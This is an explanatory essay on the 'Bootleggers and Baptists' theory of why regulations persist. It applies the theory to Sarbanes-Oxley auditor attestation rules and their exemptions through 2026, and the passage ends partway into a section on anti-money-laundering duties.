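# Compliance industries and bootlegger-and-Baptist coalitions behind lasting security rules

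## How economic and moral interests combine to keep a rule

The American economist Bruce Yandle named the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory in the economics of regulation in 1983. According to the theory, a government rule is most likely to pass and stay in force when it has the support of both people who make money from it and people who think it is right. A bootlegger is any party that supports a rule for financial gain, and the term does not imply anything illegal. A Baptist is any party that supports the rule on moral or public-interest grounds. Yandle drew his first examples from environmental and consumer regulation, and commentators now apply the theory to companies that ask for laws on artificial intelligence.

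The theory may help explain why some security rules last. Governments often adopt these rules after an attack, an accident or a fraud, and some stay in force long after officials judge the threat smaller or researchers doubt that the rule does much good. One possible reason is that the rule has meanwhile created a compliance industry of auditors, consultants, software vendors, certifiers and in-house specialists whose work exists because a rule requires it. Corporate auditing, for example, owes much of its demand to statute. People in a compliance industry have a financial reason to defend the rule, but they may also sincerely believe in it, and they may be right.

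### What Yandle noticed

In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body where he reviewed proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Transportation and other agencies. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he had expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew quite a bit. He was also surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. Some even feared that the reviewers would get rid of those rules.

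He concluded that both sides were behaving sensibly. Regulators favored uniform rules because they leave fewer decisions to get wrong, are easier to enforce and cause less trouble with legislators. Companies and unions wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully written rule could provide it while people saw only its public-interest purpose.

The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Yandle knew the story from his youth in Georgia, as his former colleague Richard McKenzie recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020).

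Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) sets out what each party contributes. Baptists supply the public justification. They also watch enforcement. A congregation that objects to Sunday sales will complain about a bar that sells through its back door, so the bootlegger doesn't have to. Bootleggers put some of their expected profit into politics, and they care about the details of the rule. A ban on Sunday drinking might please the Baptists but would ruin the bootlegger, who wants less competition but the same demand. A ban on Sunday sales at legal outlets suits them both. A politician who votes for it can claim the moral purpose in public and still collect support from those who profit. In Yandle's view, neither the moral appeal nor the money is enough on its own.

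The two groups don't have to meet or even like each other. Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith later described four patterns, which *Bootleggers & Baptists* (Dudley, 2018) summarizes. In the non-cooperative pattern, the groups work separately toward the same rule. In the cooperative pattern, the bootleggers support the Baptists directly. In the covert pattern, the bootleggers make the moral argument themselves, and in the coordinated pattern, the government brings the groups together. Susan Dudley, who for the last two years of the George W. Bush administration headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, tested the theory against her own files.

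In 1990, the economist J. F. Shogren gave the theory a mathematical form in *The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers*, an article on how much bootleggers should spend to support Baptists. In a much simpler version, let *V* be what the rule is worth to a firm, and let *p(s)* be the chance that the rule survives if the firm gives *s* dollars to the moral campaign. To maximize *p(s)V − s*, the firm gives until *p′(s)V = 1*, the point where one more dollar raises its expected gain by exactly a dollar. If the campaign would succeed anyway, extra money barely changes *p* and the firm gives nothing. The absence of payments therefore does not show that a firm had nothing at stake.

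### Stigler, Peltzman and the scrubber rule

Yandle was adding to existing theory. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This was nearly the reverse of an older view that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive because new firms arrive to share it, whereas limits on entry keep the gain with existing firms.

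Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. He predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks, and where the roads could bear the load. All three predictions held. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in limits among 48 states. Road quality reflects a public concern as much as a private interest, so the test leaves open the possibility that the public interest also shaped the limits.

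This work became known as the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates rather than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase there. Stigler claimed too much, and ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman corrected some of this in 1976. Peltzman argued that no single group gets everything it wants because regulators must balance the political demands they face, and that in doing so they serve at least part of the public interest. Yandle's theory, which he called a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, explains how public-interest arguments can help private interests get their way.

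Yandle's model case is a clause in the 1977 Clean Air Act. Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide. A power plant can reduce these emissions by burning low-sulfur coal, such as coal from the western states, or by installing a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur from the exhaust gas. By his account, the law required scrubbers at all newly built coal-fired plants, even those that burned low-sulfur coal.

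An example with invented figures shows why that detail mattered. Suppose eastern high-sulfur coal costs $30 a ton and scrubbing adds $10, while western low-sulfur coal costs $35 delivered and needs no scrubber. A plant that is free to choose buys western coal and saves $5 a ton. If every plant must use a scrubber, eastern coal still costs $40 with scrubbing, but western coal rises to $45. The plant then buys eastern coal, and the western mines lose their advantage even though their coal is as clean as before.

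Groups tied to eastern high-sulfur coal celebrated the law, and so did most environmental groups. Western miners and electricity customers had no reason to celebrate, and Yandle adds that in some cases neither did people who wanted clean air. That could happen because a costly duty that falls only on new plants makes it cheaper to keep old ones running. Yandle's account shows who gained and who applauded, but it is weak evidence of what caused the clause because it does not trace the clause to particular lobbyists or votes.

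The case also illustrates what economists call raising rivals' costs, in which a firm gains from a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more. This can happen even when every firm pays the same amount. If compliance costs each firm $1 million a year, a firm with $1 billion in sales spends 0.1 percent of its sales on it, while a firm with $10 million spends 10 percent. An incumbent, meaning a firm already established in the market when a government makes or reviews a rule, can therefore dislike the expense and still benefit overall.

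### Why such a coalition makes a rule last

Suppose a rule costs 10 million customers $2 a year each and earns 20 firms $500,000 a year each. The customers lose $20 million a year in total and the firms gain $10 million, so the rule causes a net financial loss. But each firm has far more reason to lobby for the rule than each customer has to lobby against it.

A customer who spends an hour writing to a legislator has probably given up more than the $2 at stake, and one letter among 10 million won't change the outcome. A firm that spends $100,000 on a lobbyist comes out $400,000 ahead if that keeps the rule for another year. If each of the 20 firms contributes a tenth of its gain from the rule, together they have $1 million a year to spend. The customers could match that with ten cents each, but collecting ten cents from 10 million strangers would cost more than it raised, so only the firms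 will lobby. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that small groups of producers organize far better than scattered consumers do.

Despite this arithmetic, the rule is worth having if it prevents more than $10 million a year in harm. The 20 firms will lobby for it just as hard whether or not it does.

A rule's constituency is a group with enough at stake in the rule, and enough organization, to defend it politically. It tends to grow over time because companies can't recover the money they spend on compliance. Before a rule takes effect, a company may fight it to avoid buying the required equipment. Five years later, the company has bought the equipment, and repeal would only let a new competitor enter without the same expense. Dudley says that once a rule is in place, firms have either complied or gone out of business. When officials ask which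 rules to remove, companies rarely name those they have already paid to comply with.

Dudley found this pattern in the first 18 months of the Trump administration, which had ordered agencies to eliminate two rules for every new one. Most of the claimed deregulation involved minor changes or the removal of rules so recent that firms had not yet invested in them. For example, despite protests from many organic producers, the Department of Agriculture rescinded animal-welfare standards for organic meat and eggs that the Obama administration had issued on its last day. Dudley believes that a few years later no organic farm would have supported repeal. Her evidence fits the theory, but recent rules are also legally easier to undo. Congress can strike down a new federal rule by joint resolution, as it did in 2017 with one on the labor records of government contractors.

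Individuals, like companies, invest in complying with a rule. A specialist who has spent three years learning a rule has knowledge that would be worth little without it. An outside firm that checks compliance may depend on the rule for a whole line of business. Dudley encountered such firms when European negotiators asked the United States to let manufacturers certify the safety of low-risk electrical equipment themselves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, required a recognized testing laboratory to certify the equipment. The laboratories argued hard for keeping this requirement on safety grounds. Dudley, who thought the European approach was no riskier, reported in 2018 that the requirement was still in force.

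Some of these defenders earn no more than anyone else. Tullock (1975) observed in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that many programs meant to help an industry do not seem to leave its members any better off, yet ending the programs would cause those members large losses. He explained that the benefit went to whoever was in the industry at the start and has since become part of the price of entering it.

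Suppose, for example, that a city limits the number of taxis, and a permit to run one yields $50,000 a year beyond ordinary wages and expenses. Investors who can earn 5 percent elsewhere will pay up to $50,000 ÷ 0.05, or $1 million, for it. The first holder, who received the permit free, sells it and leaves with $1 million. The buyer earns $50,000 a year on that $1 million, the same 5 percent as elsewhere, and so makes no special profit. If the city then opens the trade to everyone, the permit becomes worthless and the buyer loses the $1 million. A buyer who borrowed $800,000 of it still owes the bank. The buyer will fight hard against repeal to avoid this loss, not out of greed.

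Real prices were less extreme because buyers knew the city might deregulate. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated* reports a 1994 analysis of New York taxi permits. At 5 percent interest, the income from leasing out a permit forever was worth $240,000, which implies $12,000 a year, but permits sold for only $100,000. Buyers were therefore earning 12 percent, and the extra 7 points paid them for the risk of deregulation. At that rate, the imaginary permit above would sell for about $417,000 instead of $1 million. Its owner would have less to lose and a weaker claim to compensation, but would still have plenty of reason to lobby.

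If repeal is worth more to customers than the permits are to their holders, the public should be able to buy the holders out and leave everyone better off, which is one reason to find the trap puzzling. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, in *No transitional gains traps* (2012), sided with the economist Donald Wittman in calling it "a bit of a puzzle". In practice such deals are awkward. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, describes one from Dublin, which gave established operators new licenses to sell to newcomers. Kay says this eased the problem but did not end it. A compliance specialist would be even harder to buy out, because training and reputation have no market price.

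### What breaks the coalition

In 1983, Yandle listed four changes that can weaken the demand for a rule, and most of his examples came from the deregulation then under way.

- **Technology.** Microwave, satellite and computer systems outgrew the wired network that supported AT&T's telephone monopoly. The company then saw more profit in the new fields that regulation had closed to it than in the old one that regulation protected.
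- **Demography.** As people moved, the routes that regulators had fixed for truckers made less sense.
- **Factor costs,** meaning the prices of labor, materials and capital. Dearer fuel raised the cost of roundabout routes and empty return trips.
- **New information.** Voters or consumers may discover that a rule costs them more than it gives them.

A fifth change affects the supply of rules. Reform becomes more likely when the institutions that make them are changing for other reasons, such as when an agency gets new leaders or control of the congressional committee that oversees it shifts.

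Taxi permits lost value in the first of these ways after Kay wrote that the harm done by restrictive licensing was irreversible. Uber and similar services put more cars on the road, and the price of permits fell even though the old limits remained law. For a security rule, the most relevant item is new information, such as a lower estimate of the threat. The theory implies that such an estimate may not be enough to change the rule when the people who learn of it have little at stake and the rule's supporters have a great deal.

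A rule can also survive the loss of its Baptists. American law requires refiners to blend renewable fuel, much of it ethanol made from corn, into gasoline and diesel. Many environmentalists withdrew their support as evidence of harm to water and climate accumulated. In 2017 the EPA proposed modest cuts to the required volumes. Senators from corn states threatened to delay the president's nominees to the agency, and the final volumes were higher than proposed. By then, Dudley notes, the rule's defenders spoke of protecting rural communities instead of the climate. This is a problem for the strict claim that a lasting rule needs independent moral support, because the bootleggers replaced one moral argument with another and largely made the new one themselves.

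### Objections to the theory

The bootlegger-and-Baptist theory fits almost every rule, so it does little to explain any of them. Nearly every rule enriches somebody and has a respectable purpose that somebody will praise. The covert pattern, in which a single company can play both parts, makes the theory even easier to apply. Yandle himself wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and McKenzie remembers colleagues asking what was wrong with an argument so "neat and settled". The problem is worse because much of the literature comes from writers who favor less regulation and choose their examples accordingly.

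The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* shows how the survival of a doubtful rule can be mistaken for evidence of the theory meant to explain it. It cites research finding little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed Sunday alcohol bans, and it credits Yandle's theory with exposing the bootlegger influence behind such laws. But a useless law can also survive because nobody has bothered to repeal it.

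The bootlegger-and-Baptist theory makes predictions that could prove false. Bootleggers should care more about the details of a rule that limit competition than about its stated goal. Rules backed by only one of the two groups should be abandoned more often than rules backed by both. Testing the theory requires studying rules that were abandoned as well as rules that lasted.

Support from both economic and moral interests does not prove that they are what keeps a rule in place. The rule may last because the threat is real, because officials fear blame for relaxing it, or because the legislature is too busy to revisit it. Economists commonly explain taxi licensing, for example, as a favor to the first generation of permit owners, but an FTC paper on taxi regulation examines whether the same rules have an efficiency rationale.

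Better evidence comes from Arkansas, where the coalition includes actual liquor sellers and Baptists. The state lets each county vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. In the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl traced the funding of these campaigns. Supporters of legalization need signatures from 38 percent of registered voters to get it onto the ballot. Since turnout rarely passes 50 percent, a measure that reaches the ballot almost always wins, so opponents do best to challenge the signatures in court.

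In 2008 a church-backed committee in Sharp County raised about $18,000 to oppose legalizing alcohol sales. A second committee, funded by liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the Missouri border, raised about $56,000 for the same cause. Together they spent 94.5 percent of their money on lawyers. The state supreme court threw out enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot, and the county stayed dry. In 2012 the liquor stores did not take part. The churches raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising and none on lawyers, and the county voted to allow sales.

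This comparison is much stronger evidence than a list of the rule's supporters. Moral opponents of legalization took part both times, but the liquor stores spent money only once, and one can trace that money from the stores to the lawyers to the rejected signatures. Across the state, 11 counties legalized sales between 2006 and 2020, and only one of them had faced a large campaign by liquor stores. However, the stores chose where to campaign and may have avoided counties where they expected to lose, which would make their spending look more effective than it was. Horpedahl could not say why they stayed out of Sharp County in 2012.

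The remaining objection is that the theory can be misused to dismiss rules and their defenders. A rule can be worthwhile, and its defenders honest, even if they profit from it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that a health or safety rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms, which bear the cost of drug approvals or bank regulation more easily than small ones. People who earn their living from a rule often know best what goes wrong without it. A church campaigner in Sharp County insisted that taking alcohol money was out of the question, and Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt him. The theory helps explain why a rule persists, but deciding whether it should persist requires evidence about risks and costs.

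### Four questions to ask of any case

1. **Does the group's income depend on the rule?** Company accounts, fee schedules and job advertisements can answer this, and so can a drop in revenue when a similar rule ends. The share of income matters more than the amount. A testing laboratory with many private customers has less to lose from a change at OSHA than one that lives on required certificates.

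2. **Did it act to keep the rule?** A motive is not an action. The evidence lies in lobbying disclosures, comments on proposed rules, testimony, lawsuits and campaign contributions. Horpedahl, in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, relied on mandatory disclosure reports to show who paid for the Arkansas campaigns. In the OSHA case, Underwriters Laboratories, a large testing company, filed comments in January 2009.

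3. **Did it have moral allies?** These are people who asked for the same rule without earning money from it, such as churches, unions or the families of victims. Their funding needs checking too. Dudley knew of no workplace safety advocates who had raised concerns about the European approach, which suggests that the laboratories were making the moral argument on their own.

4. **Did the rule outlast a fall in assessed threat or value because of them?** This takes two separate findings. Someone credible must have judged the threat smaller or the rule less useful, and the group's efforts must have made the difference. The best evidence would be a proposal to relax the rule that officials dropped after the group stepped in, alongside a similar rule without defenders that fell. The OSHA requirement survived, but the agency was already reluctant to reopen a settled rule, so it might well have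 survived without the laboratories.

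## Corporate auditors and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act gave auditors more work, although auditors had approved the accounts of both companies. It deals with company accounts rather than physical threats, but the private work it created is unusually easy to see because American listed companies publish what they pay their auditors.

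### What section 404 requires

Section 404 concerns internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls too and give its own opinion, called an attestation. Every public company must comply with 404(a), but many small or newly listed ones are exempt from 404(b).

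The Act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that registers audit firms, inspects their work, writes auditing standards and disciplines offenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, approves the board's rules and budget.

An attestation costs money because it takes extra hours. An auditor who checks only the financial statements can confirm many figures directly, for instance by asking a bank how much cash the company holds. To give an opinion on the controls, the auditor must also test their design and find out whether employees follow them. If a company requires two managers to sign for any payment above $50,000, the auditor has to judge whether that rule would catch a false invoice, then check a sample of those payments for both signatures.

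The company chooses and pays the auditor. It usually gets one bill for the whole audit, so researchers estimate the price of the attestation by comparing companies that need one with companies that don't.

### What the attestation costs

Early estimates of the cost of complying with the internal-control requirement varied widely. In 2003, the SEC predicted an average of $91,000 a year per company, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). A professional association for finance executives later reported that companies with less than $100 million in market value expected to spend about $824,000.

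Size limits in the rules made a better test possible. Companies in the United States could delay complying with section 404 if their public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) was under $75 million. Foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay only the auditor's attestation. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, so if a difference appears between them once the law applies to only one, the law is probably the cause.

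Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used these limits and found that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. A share price reflects both the benefits and the costs that investors expect from a rule, so the shares should have risen if investors had valued the extra assurance at more than it cost.

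Iliev's result applies to companies near the limits in the law's first years, and for American companies it combines the managers' assessment with the auditor's. Companies may also hold down their float to stay exempt, which makes companies on either side of the line less comparable. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, used the crowding of companies below $75 million as evidence of how much they would pay to avoid the rule.

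*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, gives more recent figures. It tracks the audit fees of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay for a trial run, and it rose by only $47,000 the year after.

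Growing companies pay more for audits anyway, so GAO also adjusted for revenue, using 96 of the companies. Those that needed an attestation paid 19 percent more than those that didn't. At that rate, the attestation accounts for about 16 cents of every dollar they pay their auditors. GAO warned that its sample does not represent all public companies.

The expense is harder on small companies. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. In a 2023 survey, the consultancy Protiviti found that internal compliance costs averaged around $1.8 million for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, or less than 0.02 percent of their revenue.

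Auditors and their clients also blame the PCAOB for rising costs. One member of a company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, told GAO that the hours spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007.

### Whether it prevents errors

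The usual measure of benefit is the number of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies restated more often than others. But the SEC's figures for 2014 to 2016 are less clear:

| Type of company | Attestation required? | Average share making a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest companies | No | 2.5% |
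| Mid-sized companies | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest companies | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed "emerging growth" companies | No | 4.0% |

The smallest companies did about as well without an attestation as mid-sized companies did with one. Emerging growth companies did worst, but they are generally young, and young companies may make more mistakes regardless of who checks their controls. A company without an outside check may also miss errors it should correct, which would make its record look better than it is.

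Attestations give some warning of restatements. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, 34 percent of companies that later restated their financial statements had received a bad opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before, while the other 66 percent had received a good one. Attestation may also prompt companies to fix weak controls. Research by Ge, Koester and McVay suggests that exempt companies take longer to do so, and the accounting firm Schneider Downs lists this among the arguments against wider exemptions.

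In April 2011 the SEC's accountants concluded that the rule's benefits to investors outweighed its cost for medium-sized companies. Claims Journal (2011) reported that they also found compliance costs falling and no evidence that changing the rule would encourage more companies to list their shares. With Iliev's result, these findings make a reasonable case for exempting very small companies and a weaker one for exempting companies worth a billion dollars or more.

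### Twenty years of exemptions

Companies began to resist almost at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Foes Aim to Limit Company Oversight* (2006) describes how an SEC advisory committee proposed exemptions that year for smaller companies, many of them in high technology. One would have freed companies worth less than $700 million from the internal-control requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, argued that such companies could not afford to comply.

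Several well-known figures wrote to oppose the exemption, including John Bogle, founder of the fund manager Vanguard; John Biggs, former head of the pension manager TIAA-CREF; and Charles Bowsher, a former head of GAO. "People will ask who was responsible," they warned. Companies with a float of $75 million or more remained subject to the rule.

In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its first standard for auditing internal controls with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, told a House committee that the new standard and the SEC's guidance for managers would lower costs for small companies. He also opposed giving those companies more time to comply, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox 404 costs will go down but no more delays*.

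The change reduced auditors' income. A critical article in ProMarket describes a kind of exchange in which the firms accepted much less revenue from section 404(b) while regulators left their growing consulting businesses largely alone. The article notes that regulators took only a handful of minor enforcement actions against the firms between 2002 and 2012. This is consistent with a bargain, but it could also be that the firms simply lost the dispute over fees and enforcement was weak.

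The SEC kept postponing the attestation for companies under $75 million until Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The same law required the SEC to study ways to reduce the burden on companies worth between $75 million and $250 million (Posner, 2011, *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*). The SEC received letters on the study from the audit firms Ernst & Young and Grant Thornton, the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and the biotechnology industry's trade association (SEC, 2010). In the study, the SEC's accountants advised against an exemption.

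Congress created another exemption a year later in the JOBS Act of 2012, which excused newly listed companies from auditor attestation for up to five years if their revenue was below a limit, now $1.235 billion. The act was meant to encourage companies to go public, although the SEC's accountants had found no evidence that relaxing section 404(b) would do that. In 2025, GAO still considered the effect on the number of new listings unclear.

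In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million from the auditor attestation requirement. This mainly benefited businesses such as biotechnology companies, which may spend years developing a drug before selling anything. Several had told the SEC in writing that they would use the savings to hire scientists or run clinical trials, and one expected to save about $1 million that year. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* credits business lobbies with persuading the SEC to reduce the requirement over the years.

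Auditors and investors were not always allies in this period. Ho reports in *Accounting Firms Urge SEC to Approve PCAOB’s Auditor Independence Rule Changes* that accounting firms wanted the SEC to approve a 2020 revision of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients, while investor advocates wanted the SEC to reject it.

### The fight over the regulator

The firms have also resisted rules that would have given them more work. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed that auditors look harder for signs that a client was breaking the law. The largest firms fought the plan and tried to recruit clients against it, warning that audit fees would soar, according to The Irish Times' *Audit firms fight to block expansion of fraud detection role* (2023). The extra work would have meant more paid hours, but the new duty would also have made auditors more responsible for finding fraud, and so easier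 to blame for missing it.

Accounting firms also opposed new disclosure rules about auditors. The Irish Times' *Accounting firms try to block new US disclosure rules about auditors* (2025) reports that Deloitte complained in a letter that the pace of PCAOB rulemaking was causing "stress in the system". The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, said smaller firms might stop auditing public companies.

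In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The board's survival is therefore little evidence of how much support it had.

The PCAOB's position has weakened since. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million. Later that month it named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019, as the board's chairman. In June the board proposed withdrawing parts of its 2024 quality-control standards. Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, notes that one of those parts required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems. By August the board planned to close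 its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

The SEC is also hiring for its own new enforcement group. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) think this group may replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditor misconduct. The board still writes auditing standards, and in November 2026 it proposed changes to one, inviting comments until January 4, 2027 (Legal 500, *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters*, 2026).

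### The 2026 proposal

The largest threat to section 404(b) so far came in May 2026, when the SEC proposed limiting it to companies that have a public float of at least $2 billion and have filed public reports for at least five years. The requirement now generally covers companies with a float of $700 million or more, and those with a float above $75 million and at least $100 million in revenue.

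Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports the SEC's estimate that the proposal would exempt about 1,596 more companies from attestation. That is roughly 60 percent of the companies now subject to it, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. In all, about 81 percent of public companies would be exempt, but they represent only 6.5 percent of the market by public float.

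Audit firms could lose more than $400 million in fees from the SEC's audit rule rollback, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Divided among 1,596 companies, that is about $250,000 each, close to the $219,000 increase that GAO measured when companies became subject to the rule.

In July the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade association, responded to the proposal in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). It supported simpler rules and lower costs in general, but said the exemptions went too far. It opposed the five-year exemption for newly listed companies of any size, which would cover even a technology company worth more than $1 trillion.

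Internal auditors, who work inside companies, are in a similar dispute. The New York Stock Exchange wants to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department. The Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*).

Several groups that do not sell audits also objected to the SEC's proposal:

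- AFREF (2026), the education fund of the consumer coalition Americans for Financial Reform, argued that Congress had required attestation to prevent frauds like those at Enron and WorldCom.
- NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, said investors would get less information, of lower quality, and get it later.
- The CFA Institute (2026) urged investors to keep writing to the SEC after the formal deadline and to ask companies whether they planned to use the exemptions.

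NASBA (2026), which represents the state boards that license accountants, took a middle position. It asked the SEC to consider alternatives, such as having inspectors review managers' own assessments at riskier companies, before dropping attestation so widely. Such reviews would preserve some outside checking, but not necessarily the auditors' fees.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the SEC's plans, calling them a necessary rebalancing of costs and benefits. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that three of the four witnesses at a 2025 House hearing had already made the costs of section 404(b) their main criticism. One of them, the corporate governance scholar Lawrence Cunningham, supported new thresholds for companies with low revenue. Cunningham (2025) conceded that passive investors rely on the law's disclosures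 as safeguards for the whole market, but objected that each company must pay for them, at the expense of its employees and active investors.

Some researchers gave the SEC evidence that earlier exemptions for low-revenue companies had led to more investment without a detectable fall in the quality of accounts, but they cautioned against applying that result to the much larger companies in the new proposal. The law professor Georgiev (2026) doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt most public companies from a requirement that Congress designed for them.

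The SEC had not yet adopted the proposal in late 2026. Its *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) records a meeting about the proposal on November 9. The SEC could adopt it as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* (2026).

### Applying the four questions

Auditors' income depends partly on the rule. Based on GAO's figures, an audit firm would lose about a sixth of its fee from each newly exempt client, but it would still audit the client's financial statements. Employees who specialize in testing controls have more to lose, like the taxi-permit buyers in Tullock's transitional gains trap.

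**Did they act to keep it?** Auditors acted to keep it in 2026, but the earlier evidence is thinner. Ernst & Young and Grant Thornton took part in the 2010 debate by sending letters, but the list of letters doesn't show which side they took. The fights of 2023 and 2025 show that auditors don't defend regulation in general. They defended a service they already sold but resisted new duties and closer supervision.

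The auditors have had moral allies since before the current dispute. Bogle and his co-signers opposed a broad exemption in 2006, and state regulators and consumer advocates opposed one in 2026. A council of audit committee members also wrote to defend attestation in 2026, but its support should count for less because it is an advisory committee of the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade association.

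The evidence does not show that auditors kept the attestation requirement in place after its assessed value fell. Congress removed the requirement for the smallest companies, for which Iliev found a net loss. It has survived for large companies since 2004, but no comparable finding showed that it had lost its value for them. The SEC's accountants endorsed the requirement for medium-sized companies, but Congress and the SEC later exempted many of them.

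The auditors may have been unable to prevent these exemptions partly because their opponents were organized too. In the usual version of the theory, the customers are scattered. Here, the companies paying for attestations each had hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake and could work through the Chamber of Commerce or the biotechnology lobby, while the investors whom the rule protects were scattered.

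The SEC's decision on the $2 billion threshold will be a better test, because the auditors and their allies have now stated their objections in writing. If the SEC retreats, its explanation may show whether it did so because of those objections or because it may lack the legal power to go ahead, as Georgiev argues.

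## Consultants, banks and anti-money-laundering rules

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money, for example by passing off drug profits as a restaurant's takings. American law requires banks to look for it. Banks earn no fee for this work, unlike the auditors who check a company's controls, but they spend heavily on it. Some of that money goes to consultants, software companies and specialists who would have less to sell without the law.

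### What banks must do

Anti-money-laundering duties began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. The banking industry and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe the history since then as "a largely one-way ratchet" in which the system's aims and scope kept growing. Congress has never raised the $10,000 threshold. That sum bought roughly as much in 1970 as $80,000 does now, so inflation has extended the reporting duty to many more transactions without a vote.

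A bank must identify each new customer, and some governments now want DNA suppliers to make the same kind of check on their buyers. The bank must also watch accounts for unusual activity and file a suspicious-activity report when it finds some. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system, and investigators can search them.

Suppose a café that normally deposits $3,000 in cash each week starts depositing $9,500 three times a week. The bank's software flags the account because each deposit is just below the amount that triggers a cash report. Splitting up deposits to avoid those reports is a crime, but the café may have started catering weddings. A bank employee must investigate and decide whether to report the deposits as suspicious.

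Weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress widened anti-money-laundering duties through the Patriot Act. The act made terrorist financing a central target, extended compliance duties to more kinds of business, required closer checks on accounts held for foreign banks and raised the penalties for violations. Before the attacks, banks had strongly resisted some of these duties, including a general duty to investigate their customers. According to Judge and Kashyap, these met no meaningful resistance after the attacks.

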